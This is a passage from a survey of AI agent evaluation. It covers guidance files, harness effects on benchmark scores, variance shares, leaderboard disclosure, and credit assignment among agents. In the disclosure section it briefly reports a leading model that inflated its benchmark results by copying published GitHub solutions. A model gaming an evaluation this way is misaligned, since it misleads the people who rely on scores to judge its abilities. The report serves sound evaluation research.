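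Feedback is the most likely reason this guidance helped when the self-written guidance in Li and colleagues' experiment did harm. It also makes the comparison with people less even, since nobody had tuned the curated guidance to GPT-6 Luna by watching it fail. The 4.3-point lead amounts to fewer than four of the 83 tasks. It also depended on a preliminary stage in which the optimising agent improved its own instructions on other tasks. Without that stage, the result was 55.9%, about the same as with curated guidance.

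### Instructions that agents follow without succeeding more often

Developers also often give coding agents a file called AGENTS.md that describes a project and explains how to work on it. More than 60,000 public projects have one. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. The agents generated files for both sets, and the less familiar projects also had files written by their developers.

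Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second. Developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The p-value of 0.21 for the developers' files implies a 95% interval from roughly −1% to +6%, so a modest benefit is possible, but a gain as large as the SkillsBench average is not. Generated files also raised the cost of a task by 20% and 23%.

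The agents did act on the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. However, project overviews did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Changing who wrote the file made no consistent difference. When weaker models received files written by stronger ones, their success rate rose by 2% on one set of tasks and fell by 3% on the other.

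Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the file and 55.6% with it, and Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. This is weak evidence on its own, because Khatri calculates that the experiment would have detected a true effect of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. It could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in SkillsBench.

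Khatri's reading of the near misses is more useful. In one, the agent built a whole compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, it renewed an expired login after a failure, though the task required renewing it in advance. Khatri judges that these agents lacked implementation skill, and that no fact about the project would have made up for that lack.

The two kinds of guidance probably differ in effect because guidance helps less when the worker can already find what it needs. A coding agent can read the code, so an overview mostly repeats what it could find anyway, but it can't work out from its files where an agency publishes flood thresholds. The SkillsBench gains were 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, which fits this explanation. But the software engineering gain is still far larger than what the AGENTS.md files added, so the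 field can't be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of the guidance's content, because they compared tailored and general guidance on the same tasks. Tailored guidance added 20.0 points. General guidance added 3.0, close to the result for developers' AGENTS.md files. But part of the difference comes from Claude not reading the general guidance, since it opened guidance in only 16% of the runs in which it had to search the general collection. A cleaner test would require the same worker to read each kind in turn.

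The AGENTS.md files may also have had little to add in these experiments, because Gloaguen and colleagues had an agent rewrite the original requests for the 138 less familiar tasks as detailed specifications. An ordinary request might leave out conventions that a good file would supply.

A file can also be useful without raising the success rate. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the full set 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67 and finished about ten minutes sooner on average. Khatri noticed this only when looking through the results afterwards, and it is based on few tasks, so it needs confirming. A company that cares about speed might still want such a warning.

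### The same model in another harness

The harness can matter as much as the written guidance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs and additions to real software. The model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard harness. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a vendor, and different teams built the harnesses with different budgets. The scores are evidence that the setup around the model matters as a whole, but they don't show which part of it made the difference.

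GPT-6 Astra is a more extreme example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

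The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, because they can all use the standard harness. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support, but comparing that score with another model's score in the standard harness would credit Astra with the work of OpenAI's engineers.

A harness also affects how much a model gains from guidance. SkillsBench has results for Claude Opus 4.7 in two harnesses:

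| | No guidance | Curated guidance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% |

With guidance, the harness makes a difference of about 8 points for this model, but a tester who ran only the conditions in the first column would conclude that it hardly matters.

### Why the shares of variance disagree

A different study seems to contradict these large effects. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. One harness offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The others, Pi and OpenCode, had separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. These are the shares of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded:

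| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
| Interaction of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else | 65.0% |

The 0.29% share is small partly because a single attempt either succeeds or fails, which leaves much variation that no model or harness can explain. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 84.1% of the tasks in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. Even that 7.5-point difference accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance in outcomes across those two sets of runs. The average over three models is lower because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by only 0.9 and 1.7 points.

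Because each combination has only one counted attempt per task, the 65% includes both chance and any tendency of a model or a harness to do well on particular tasks.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, report a much larger harness share, partly because they calculate it from average scores. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks of four types, three times each. The calculation for each type of task goes as follows:

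1. Average the scores over all its tasks. This gives 75 numbers, one for each combination of model, harness and run.
2. Apply the additive model, which splits each number into the overall average, a model effect, a harness effect, an interaction and the deviation of that particular run.
3. Square each of the last four parts and add up the squares over all 75 numbers. This gives four sums, SS(model), SS(harness), SS(interaction) and SS(runs), which together make up SS(total).
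4. Calculate

harness share = [SS(harness) + SS(interaction)] / SS(total)

Averaged over the four types of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. The harness share is 24% if we choose to include the interaction in it. The model share calculated the same way would be 70%, and both figures would include the interaction.

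Zhang and colleagues found almost the reverse on 100 software tasks:

| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The minimal harness could not retry a failed step or check the work. The full harness checked every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Zhang and colleagues calculate that scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models.

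The three studies are easier to compare after removing the variation between tasks and between runs as far as their data allow. The shares of what remains are:

| | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 71% | 15% | 15% |

(The first two interaction figures include some noise.) Dan and colleagues' harness share is therefore not far from the medical study's, once both describe the same kind of variation. Zhang and colleagues' share really does differ from those two, and the choice of models and harnesses accounts for much of the difference.

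Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard and designed harnesses that differed widely, so the harness naturally had the larger effect on scores. Dan and colleagues compared finished harnesses and included one model, Inkling, that was clearly weaker than the others. The choice of model accounts for 80% of the differences in score when Inkling is included. Without Inkling, six scores remain, the differences between them are small, and the choice of model accounts for about a third of those differences. Similarly, in the medical study, scores on questions about long patient histories varied more between models than between harnesses when all five models were included, but the reverse was true for the three models that the paper features most.

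The harness's effect also depends on the tasks. In the repaired software benchmark, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 96% of the tasks in almost every harness, so a better harness could improve little. In the medical study, the harness share is 24% on average but 40% for questions about long patient histories, which don't fit into the model's context all at once.

Much of the harness effect in medicine came from whether the agent delivered an answer. The share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses, but on questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of the ten comparisons. One harness, ZeroClaw, ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations with Qwen3.6, so a low score there is poor evidence that the model can't do them.

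Wang and colleagues also switched off individual parts of a harness they had built. Removing a tool that kept a plan in front of the model lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success on browser tasks by 18 points, but Qwen3.6 did just as well without it.

Harnesses that produce similar scores may differ in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in the command-line harness, where it solved slightly more tasks.

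### How much of a difference is chance

In a small test on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 on an identical rerun. These scores match 11 and 13 successes out of 15, so the whole gain could come from two tasks.

Averaging over more tasks reduces this problem, but some larger studies still have it. On the medical tasks that involved processing whole sets of documents or images, differences between runs accounted for 40% of the variance and the model for 36%. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the harness changes how models rank is also less certain than it looks. They count six reversals in nine comparisons. Each of their scores comes from 200 attempts and has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the attempts are independent, while the models were at most 5 points apart in any harness. Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6 beating GPT-5.4 by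 half a point, or one attempt in 200. The improvement from the minimal to the full harness is much more certain, because it averaged 10 points and all three models improved.

For a leaderboard, the total variation caused by harnesses matters less than whether they change the order of the models. A harness that adds 10 points to every model changes every score and leaves the ranking intact. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well rankings would hold up on 22 benchmarks. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and can be written as

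reliability = *M* / [*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *R*/(*th*)]

*M* is the variance of the lasting differences between models, *T* is the variance of their strengths on particular tasks, *H* is the variance of their strengths in particular harnesses, and *R* is the remaining variance. The benchmark has *t* tasks and *h* harnesses.

Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*t* and the last term but doesn't affect *H*/*h*. For example, if *M* and *H* are equal and the benchmark uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. A third harness would raise the limit to 0.75.

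Hardy and colleagues estimated that the reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Adding unlimited tasks would raise it by at most 0.097. When they instead ranked pairs of a model and a harness, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. A buyer who intends to use one of the exact pairs tested can therefore trust many of these leaderboards, but they are often unreliable for judging which model is better in general. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each, so these reliability estimates are uncertain.

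### What a leaderboard would have to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every score come with a "harness card" describing the software around the model. Their proposal and the results above suggest that a leaderboard should publish at least:

- the exact version of the model and its reasoning setting
- the harness, its version, and how it manages tools, context, retries and checks
- everything the model could read, including any guidance that somebody tuned to the benchmark
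- whether the model could reach the internet
- the limits on time and tokens, the number of attempts, and the rule for counting reruns
- the version of the tasks and of the program that grades them

Some of these details look minor but greatly affect the score. Dan and colleagues describe a leading model that appeared to solve 351 tasks but had copied published solutions to them from GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

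The wording of the tasks can matter just as much. In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a computer, and the hidden test expected the name "Sample". The instruction didn't say to drop the ending from "Sample.app", and no configuration passed. After engineers added that detail, all five systems tested solved the task. Anyone who compared the two results without knowing about the edit would have thought the models had improved. Altogether, Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks.

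With full disclosure, readers can see which system earned a score, but separating the model's contribution from the rest also requires a crossed design. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in each of at least two harnesses that differ in some important way, with the same tasks and limits. The leaderboard should publish the score of every pairing instead of only the best one for each model. If one model leads in every harness by more than chance would explain, it is reasonable to call it better on those tasks with harnesses of that kind. If the lead depends on the harness, as the formula of Hardy and colleagues allows for, the ranking applies only to pairings of model and harness.

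For ARC-AGI-3, this would mean testing Astra's competitors with context management designed for them. The two published scores aren't enough to predict how much those competitors would gain.

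## Finding which agent made the difference inside a system

A benchmark score describes a whole system, so it doesn't show which agent to fix when a team of agents keeps failing. A developer can change an agent, run the system again and compare the results, or read the log of every message and action and judge where the run went wrong. Reading the log takes less work because the system doesn't have to run again, but the developer has to guess what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

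### Four ways to change an agent

Lu and colleagues, whose formula covers both leave-one-out and the Shapley value, compared four kinds of change:

- Removal. They delete the agent and run the rest of the system without it.
- Imagined removal. A language model predicts whether the system would have succeeded without the agent. Nothing runs again.
- Replacement. The agent keeps its role, prompt and tools but runs on a different model. In the main experiments, GPT-OSS-120B took over from GPT-5.4.
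- Prompt improvement. An automatic optimiser rewrites the agent's prompt, and everything else about the agent stays the same.

Their most detailed results come from PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft. Five specialised agents worked on these tasks in four arrangements. In the independent arrangement, the agents had no contact. In the decentralised one, they shared their findings as equals. The centralised arrangement added an orchestrator that assigned the work, and the hybrid one added an orchestrator but also let the workers talk to each other.

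To see how evenly each kind of change spreads the credit, Lu and colleagues calculated a Shapley value for every agent, dropped any minus sign, and divided by the total to get the agent's share *p*(*i*). For *n* agents, they then computed the normalised entropy

*H* = −(1/ln *n*) Σ *p*(*i*) ln *p*(*i*)

which is 1 when all agents have equal shares and 0 when one agent has everything.

| | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
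|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Imagined removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Prompt improvement | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In the centralised system, removal gives 0.580 and replacement gives 0.929. With six agents, the value would be 0.580 if one agent had 72% of the credit and the other five split the rest equally, and 0.929 if that agent had 38%. Removal concentrates the credit on the orchestrator because the workers have no tasks without one. Replacement keeps an orchestrator in place and measures only how much the choice of model matters in that role, and it can matter as much for a worker.

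The contrast depends on having an orchestrator. In the decentralised system, replacement concentrates the credit more than removal does (0.469 against 0.713). A high entropy can also be misleading, because if changing the model hardly mattered for any of the six agents, their values would be mostly noise, which looks like evenly shared credit. The calculation also drops minus signs, so an agent that does harm gets the same share as one that does an equal amount of good.

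Some agents make a system perform worse. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, Lu and colleagues removed the agent whose removal had helped most in earlier runs. The success rate on new tasks rose by 3.5 percentage points, and token use fell by 26.5%.

Using the wrong kind of change can lead a developer to fix the wrong agent. CG-OPO, an earlier method, selects which agent's prompt to improve by measuring what happens when each agent is missing. But a system may fail without its orchestrator even if the orchestrator's prompt is already good and rewriting it would gain nothing. Installing an improved prompt for only the agent CG-OPO ranked highest gave an average success rate of 44.2% over the four task sets. When Lu and colleagues chose the agent by the effect of the improved prompt itself, the rate was 48.0% using leave-one-out and 49.1% using Shapley values.

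This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the optimiser had already rewritten every agent's prompt before the measurements began. The method helps a developer choose which finished rewrites to install, but not which prompt to rewrite first. That choice is still useful because installing every rewrite isn't always best. On PlanCraft, installing three improved prompts gave 44.2% success, while installing the full set gave 41.5%.

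### Cheaper estimates

Imagined removal used about a fifth as many tokens as real removal on PlanCraft, but its predictions were often wrong. Lu and colleagues checked them against real runs for every possible combination of agents. The predictions disagreed with the real results in 30% to 52% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In most of the errors, the judge predicted success for teams that failed.

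GPT-5.4, the stronger judge, did no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini and overestimated more. Standard ways of improving a judge made no consistent difference either. For centralised systems, all four judge models predicted the success rates of the reduced teams less accurately than always guessing the average rate would have. They ranked the teams partly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80, but part of that may come from easy cases, such as predicting that a team without its orchestrator will do badly.

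The evidence for leave-one-out is much stronger when the goal is to save tokens. Methods that test many combinations used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens, and leave-one-out's rankings of the agents correlated with Shapley rankings at 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of change. It works best when one agent is essential, because every method then ranks that agent first. It did worst on WorkBench, where two agents duplicated each other's role. It gave most agents there a value near zero, and its correlation with Shapley rankings fell to 0.10 to 0.50.

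Even so, when Lu and colleagues changed the highest-ranked agents in turn, all the rules led to similar results. A developer who only wants to know which agent to work on first can generally use leave-one-out after checking whether any two agents do the same job.

### Accuracy and ethics in a medical team

Which agent matters also depends on what the score measures. Lu and colleagues examined MDTeamGPT, a system in which agents with different medical roles discuss a case. They replaced the system's model, GPT-5-mini, with Qwen 3.5 in one agent at a time and scored the team separately on questions about diagnosis and medical ethics.

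The agents ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two scores. Replacing the Specialist's model lowered diagnostic accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 points, more than any other replacement. The Safety Reviewer was an exception, since replacing its model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8 points.

Lu and colleagues then replaced the model in three agents that seemed to harm the ethics score and contribute little to accuracy: the Specialist, the agent that sorts cases, and one that reviews the reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 points and accuracy held steady. Removing three agents, chosen by how their removal affected ethics, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The roles themselves were worth keeping, so the problem was evidently the model in them. The combined gain of 4 points is less than the 6 points from the Specialist alone, so the combined effect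 isn't the sum of the separate effects. Ethics and accuracy were also tested on different questions, so the experiment doesn't measure how ethically the team behaves while making a diagnosis.

### Reading the log for the decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can tell from the log alone which agent caused a failure. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, each for a single question. The remaining system, Magentic-One, produced the other 58 runs. Engineers designed it by hand, and it has five agents, including an orchestrator and an agent that browses the web.

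The target is the "decisive error", which they define as follows:

1. Take a failed run and one mistaken step in it.
2. Replace that step with a correct one and leave all earlier steps alone.
3. Adjust the later steps so that they are correct too.
4. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is decisive.
5. If several mistakes are decisive, choose the earliest.

Three experts identified these errors by reading the logs and checking the websites the agents had visited, which took 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements and settled those by discussion. The labels therefore record what the experts believed a correction would have done, and a method's accuracy is how often its answers match those labels.

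Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge. It read the whole log at once, or read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, or decided which half of the log contained the error and kept halving. Averaged over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct final answer, the results were:

| | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
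| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

One method was best at identifying the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and another was best at identifying the step, with 14.2%, which is only slightly better than chance. Reading the whole log at once helps the judge compare the agents, but the judge then has trouble locating the exact step in a long text. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost no decisive steps. They did better when an approximate location was enough. On the Magentic-One logs, the judge came within five steps of the error 43% of the time when it read the whole log at once.

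The methods are more useful over many failures than for any single one. For Magentic-One, all three most often identified the web-browsing agent as the cause, and so did the experts. That would be enough for a developer to know where to start, although a judge biased toward choosing that agent would have produced the same tally.

These scores are now out of date. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning models that Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tried, are hardly newer. At least five later methods (AgenTracer, AEGIS, FAMAS, A2P and RAFFLES) address the same problem. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) object that such methods usually examine each log separately with a large judge model, which is slow and can give different answers for the same failure. Their method instead compares an agent's reasoning with stored examples of past failures in the same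 system.

EAGER scored 63%, 70% and 79% at diagnosing failures in three systems. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported failures that are real with the share of real failures that are reported.) The scores are higher than those on Who&When, probably because a single working system tends to fail in the same few ways. In the system where EAGER scored 79%, which looks for the causes of software faults, two types of error accounted for 95% of the failures. Who&When is much harder because nearly every system is new to the judge, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also call their evaluation preliminary, and they don't report how an ordinary judge model would have done on the same logs. The results are good news for a company that runs one system for a long time, provided that someone keeps checking and labelling its failures.

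Better models alone may not solve the problem. GPT-5.4 is far stronger than GPT-4o, but its predictions about missing agents in the PlanCraft experiment were still poor. That task differs from finding an error, but both require a model to infer from a description how a run that never took place would have gone.

### When two agents both had to err

It may not make sense to name one decisive error, because a failure can depend on two mistakes. Suppose an orchestrator asks a worker for a company's "latest revenue" without saying whether it wants the quarterly or annual figure, and the worker copies the first figure it finds without reading the heading above it. Suppose also that a clear instruction would have led even this worker to the right figure, and that a careful worker would have noticed the ambiguity and reported both figures. Correcting either mistake would then have prevented the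 failure.

Under the definition in Who&When, both mistakes are decisive, and the orchestrator gets the blame because it acted first. Delegators write their instructions before workers carry them out, so this rule blames the delegator in every case of this kind. The rule makes scoring easier by giving each log one right answer, but it doesn't show that the vague instruction contributed more than the careless reading.

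The third step of the definition also favors blaming early mistakes. If an early mistake is removed and every later step is assumed correct, the run will nearly always succeed, so even a minor first mistake could count as decisive. The experts seem not to have applied the rule so literally. They looked for the most severe mistakes and blamed the web-browsing agent, a worker, more often than the orchestrator. Zhang, Yin and colleagues admit that judging severity can be subjective.

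Running the system again can replace some of this judgement. A tester corrects the suspect message, lets the real agents continue from there, and checks whether they now succeed. Lu and colleagues cite DoVer (Ma and colleagues, 2026) as a method that tests edits to messages or plans in this way. This test is stricter than assuming the later agents would do everything right, because they can still make their usual mistakes.

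The test can also miss a real error. Suppose a delegator asks for the wrong year's accounts and the worker also adds them up incorrectly. If either mistake was enough to cause the failure, a tester who corrects one message at a time would wrongly conclude that neither agent caused it. The tester needs four runs, which form a crossed design for a single failure: the original, one with the instruction corrected, one with the worker's step corrected, and one with both corrected.

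Each of the four needs several repetitions, because a rerun can succeed by chance even if the correction did nothing. The correction must also not give away the answer. Replacing "latest revenue" with "revenue for the 2025 financial year" tests the instruction, but writing the figure itself into the message would let almost any worker succeed.

### Planting an error and following it

Researchers who plant an error themselves know the cause and can study how the other agents respond. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model carry out a chain of arithmetic in which each stage used the result of an earlier one. They inserted five kinds of fault, 30 times each, and counted how often the final number was still correct.

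| Fault | Arithmetic | Same sums as a loan approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% |
| Wrong information in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting answers from workers | 0% | 0% |
| Acting too early | 0% | 0% |

A tool failure is obvious, and the model can do the calculation without the tool. An ambiguous instruction is harder to recover from, but the model sometimes inferred the intended meaning. The other three faults look like ordinary input, and the model almost always treated them that way. Telling the system to try again didn't help with these three, because the fault was still there on the second attempt.

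The ambiguous instruction is the case most relevant to delegation. The recovery rate was 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a repeat of the test, 20% for the smaller Haiku 4.5 and 10% for the larger Opus 4.8. With 30 runs for each model, these differences could be due to chance. Only the correct number counted as success, so a worker that replied with a question would presumably have failed, and the test may undervalue workers that handle ambiguity sensibly.

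The damage grew with the length of the chain. After a single early fault of any kind except a failed tool, an average of 0.93 later stages went wrong in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage chain. Chen and colleagues note that the design partly causes this growth, since a sum that starts from a wrong number gives a wrong result. In a task where agents can check facts independently, an error might stop spreading sooner. Still, the result helps explain why long logs are hard to diagnose. By the end of a seven-stage chain, most agents have produced wrong output, though all but one of them may have handled their input correctly.

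Chen and colleagues also tested whether repairing the system's record partway through would contain the damage. It appeared to, but they found in a further test that most of the benefit came from the trusted copy of the correct values they had supplied, and that the system had done little to detect the error itself.

Another of their experiments shows how the choice of comparison affects what gets the credit. A router, the component that decides how to handle each task, chose among four routes for 26 tasks. Ten of the tasks had missing or misleading labels. A router that followed simple rules about the labels got all ten wrong, and one that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all ten right. A basic program that matched words in the task's description, with no language model, also got all ten right. The advantage on these tasks came from reading the description, so a company could have fixed its router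 by changing what the router read. Without the word-matching program as a comparison, most people would credit the language model.

### Turning credit into rewards

Dividing credit has practical consequences in training, because each agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A single reward for the whole run, like the one that trained the Conductor, also encourages any useless steps in a successful run. *Who Deserves the Reward? (2026)* proposes SHARP, a method that gives each agent its own reward. An orchestrator, which the paper calls a planner, splits a question into subtasks, and workers search the web or run code. One model fills both roles, with different prompts.

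Each agent's reward has three parts:

reward = 0.9 × team result + 0.9 × own credit + 0.1 × tool use

The team result is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the last term scores whether the agent's tool calls were valid. To find a worker's credit, the method hides that worker's answer, lets the orchestrator finish without it, and subtracts the new team result from the original one. The paper gives two examples, each with one worker:

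| Question | With the worker's answer | With it hidden | Worker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931? | 92%, correct | 85%, wrong | +1 |
| Which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781? | No formal party, marked wrong | Democratic-Republican, marked correct | −1 |

If all their tool calls were valid, the first worker would receive 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9 and the second would receive 0 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. The software then compares each reward with those from other attempts at the same question, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more common.

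The second worker was right about the history, since formal parties did not exist in 1781, but it earned a penalty because its answer contradicted the answer key. This kind of credit measures an agent's effect on the score, so any error in the scoring also affects what the agents learn.

The method is also named after the Shapley value, but it is a leave-one-out calculation on a single run, so workers that duplicate each other get no credit. After training, 13.0% of workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, which leaves about 83% with none. The paper suggests that much of this work could be redundant, and some of it probably is. But a worker also gets zero if it does its part well and the team fails for another reason, so zero credit doesn't mean the work was useless.

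The orchestrator's credit is the average of its workers' credits, counting negative ones as zero, multiplied by a constant. In the Ashkenazi example, the worker's +1 therefore also gives the orchestrator a bonus. In the Virginia example, the orchestrator gets neither a bonus nor an extra penalty for delegating. The method never varies the orchestrator or its instructions to measure their effect. The orchestrator gets the same bonus when a skilled worker succeeds despite a vague instruction as when an ordinary worker succeeds by following an excellent one, so the reward can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the worker.

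Training with these rewards raised accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, from 47.0% to 50.8%. Giving individual credit only to the orchestrator produced 47.6%, and only to the workers, 48.0%. The benefit seems to come mainly from crediting both roles individually, but the test had only 200 questions, so the whole gain is seven or eight answers. The average over four benchmarks rose from 30.8% to 32.6%. The extra runs made each training step take about twice as long. The trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

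Failed runs need a different method because there is no success to divide among the agents. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley credit for successes and a search for the first error in failures. Their example is a team of a planner, an agent that queries a database, and an analyst. An existing method for single models treats every step after the first error as wrong. In this team, it would punish an analyst who noticed a faulty query and tried to correct it, so the analyst would learn not to correct errors. Yang and colleagues would penalise the harmful step and reward the attempted correction, even if the run still failed.

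For the Shapley part, Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the original log up to the first turn of the agent in question, then replacing that agent with a stand-in and letting the others continue. This keeps the history realistic and avoids rerunning the early steps. They claim that the shares always add up to the team's score, but this holds only if a team made up entirely of stand-ins would score zero. If it would score 0.3 and the real team scores 0.8, the shares add up to 0.5. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave testing it for later.

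Developers can also use credit to decide which prompts to rewrite, without retraining any model. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, have language models grade every agent in every round of a discussion, along with the summary that ends the round. The software averages each agent's grades over the rounds, so that a good agent isn't singled out for one bad turn, and rewrites the prompts of the lowest-scoring agents while the summary prompts stay fixed. It then holds the agents' prompts fixed and rewrites the weakest summary prompts. Because the models grade by reading the discussion, their grades could have the same errors that Lu and colleagues found in imagined removal. The team's final score provides some protection, since rewriting the wrong agent's prompt is unlikely to improve it.

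### Little work on orchestrators and messages

The method that derives an orchestrator's credit from its workers is typical of a wider gap. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed research up to May 2026 and labelled 84 works by the smallest unit that receives its own reward or credit:

| Unit | Works |
|---|---|
| Agent | 23 |
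| Role | 10 |
| Orchestrator's decisions | 8 |
| Turn | 5 |
| Message | 2 |
| None | 36 |

Only one of the two works on messages estimates what would have happened if a message had been different. Zhang chose the works by hand and warns that the counts don't represent the whole field. The pool also includes benchmarks and older theory, which explains many of the works in the last row. Still, a delegator's instruction to a worker is a message, so this collection has the least research on the unit that would best separate the prompt's contribution from the worker's.

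Zhang explains why it is hard to tell from logs whether an orchestrator's decisions helped. At each point, the orchestrator either starts a new worker or doesn't, and the log records only the branch it took. Comparing runs that had an extra worker with runs that didn't can mislead, because the orchestrator made those choices in different situations. If it starts extra workers mainly on hard tasks, the runs with extra workers will fail more often, and delegation will look harmful even when it is useful. A fair comparison requires running both branches from the same starting point or having the orchestrator sometimes choose at random.

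Long runs make this worse because when hundreds of decisions share one final reward, each decision's effect is small compared with the random variation in the outcome. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, reports that its Kimi K2.5 system can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps on a task. Its training rewards working in parallel and finishing, as well as performance. The added rewards give the orchestrator more frequent guidance, but they encourage behaviour that the designers expect to help and don't measure whether a particular decision to delegate improved the result.

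## Case reports and measurements from deployed agents

Usually, nobody can rerun a deployed agent's work with a different prompt or context to see what would have changed. The agent posts or finds something once, and investigators must rely on surviving records such as timestamps, published files and transcripts.

### Scheduled posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People set up the agents, usually with OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running and wakes it at intervals. A person could also tell an agent what to post, and a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Within days, agents were posting about their own consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and the obsolescence of humanity, and many observers assumed the agents had come up with these ideas themselves.

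Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by looking at when each agent posted. An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook has a "heartbeat". It wakes every four hours or more, reads the forum and decides whether to post. A person can prompt it at any moment. Li therefore measured the irregularity of each agent's posting with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

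Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV above 1.4. Li left out comments because an agent can reply immediately when another agent mentions it.

The data cover 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts that Li required for the calculation.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of the 9,838 agents |
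|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

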